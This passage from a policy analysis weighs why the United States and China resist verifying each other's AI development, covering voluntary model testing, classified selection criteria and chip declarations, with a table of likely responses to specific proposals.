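Even American evaluators have limited rights to examine advanced models. The government's main centre for testing them relies on voluntary agreements with the companies. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give officials up to 30 days of access before releasing a powerful model. Participation is formally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress describes the arrangement as a secret licensing system in practice. Asia Society adds that the test officials use to decide which models to examine is classified, because it could reveal what the United States knows about attacking and defending computer networks. The government is therefore unlikely to share the test with Chinese inspectors.

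This record fits the weakness explanation's prediction that a leading state would guard its methods. It gives less support to the prediction that such a state would readily let others count its chips, because Washington wants to count chips abroad but has not offered to declare its own total to China. The regime explanation fits the record less well, since there is little sign that democracy has made the US government willing to accept foreign monitors. Democracy has affected the debate, however, because employees and companies can publicly ask for verification and criticise officials who reject it.

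### Likely answers to particular proposals

Reactions so far suggest that governments will respond differently to different proposals. These judgements cover the next few years and assume that the chip gap remains wide and relations remain poor.

| Proposal | China | United States | Countries that import American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States tracks exported chips | Refuses, or uses other chips | Supports it | Mostly accept while they need the chips |
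| Joint tests for a few shared dangers | Probably willing to discuss them | Probably willing, if companies keep control of their models | Allies probably take part |
| Both powers declare their chip totals, with no limits | Reluctant while it relies on hidden suppliers | Could afford to accept but has little wish to go first | Probably follow if the two powers agree |
| Both powers limit training and admit inspectors | Refuses | Refuses | Cannot make it work alone |

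Joint tests look most promising because they don't have to reveal how many chips either country has. Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate possible subjects for talks, and the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons was among those that best combined feasibility and value. The group was very small, and the former officials in it were pessimistic about most subjects.

A declaration of chip totals would better test whether weakness or form of government explains resistance. It should cover only current totals, not where the chips came from, so that China would not have to expose its suppliers. Beijing might still refuse now because the total would reveal its shortage. If Chinese factories could one day supply most of the chips that Chinese AI companies need, and Beijing still refused an equal declaration, weakness would be a poor explanation. If Washington refused the same offer while far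 ahead, neither weakness nor authoritarian rule could explain its refusal.
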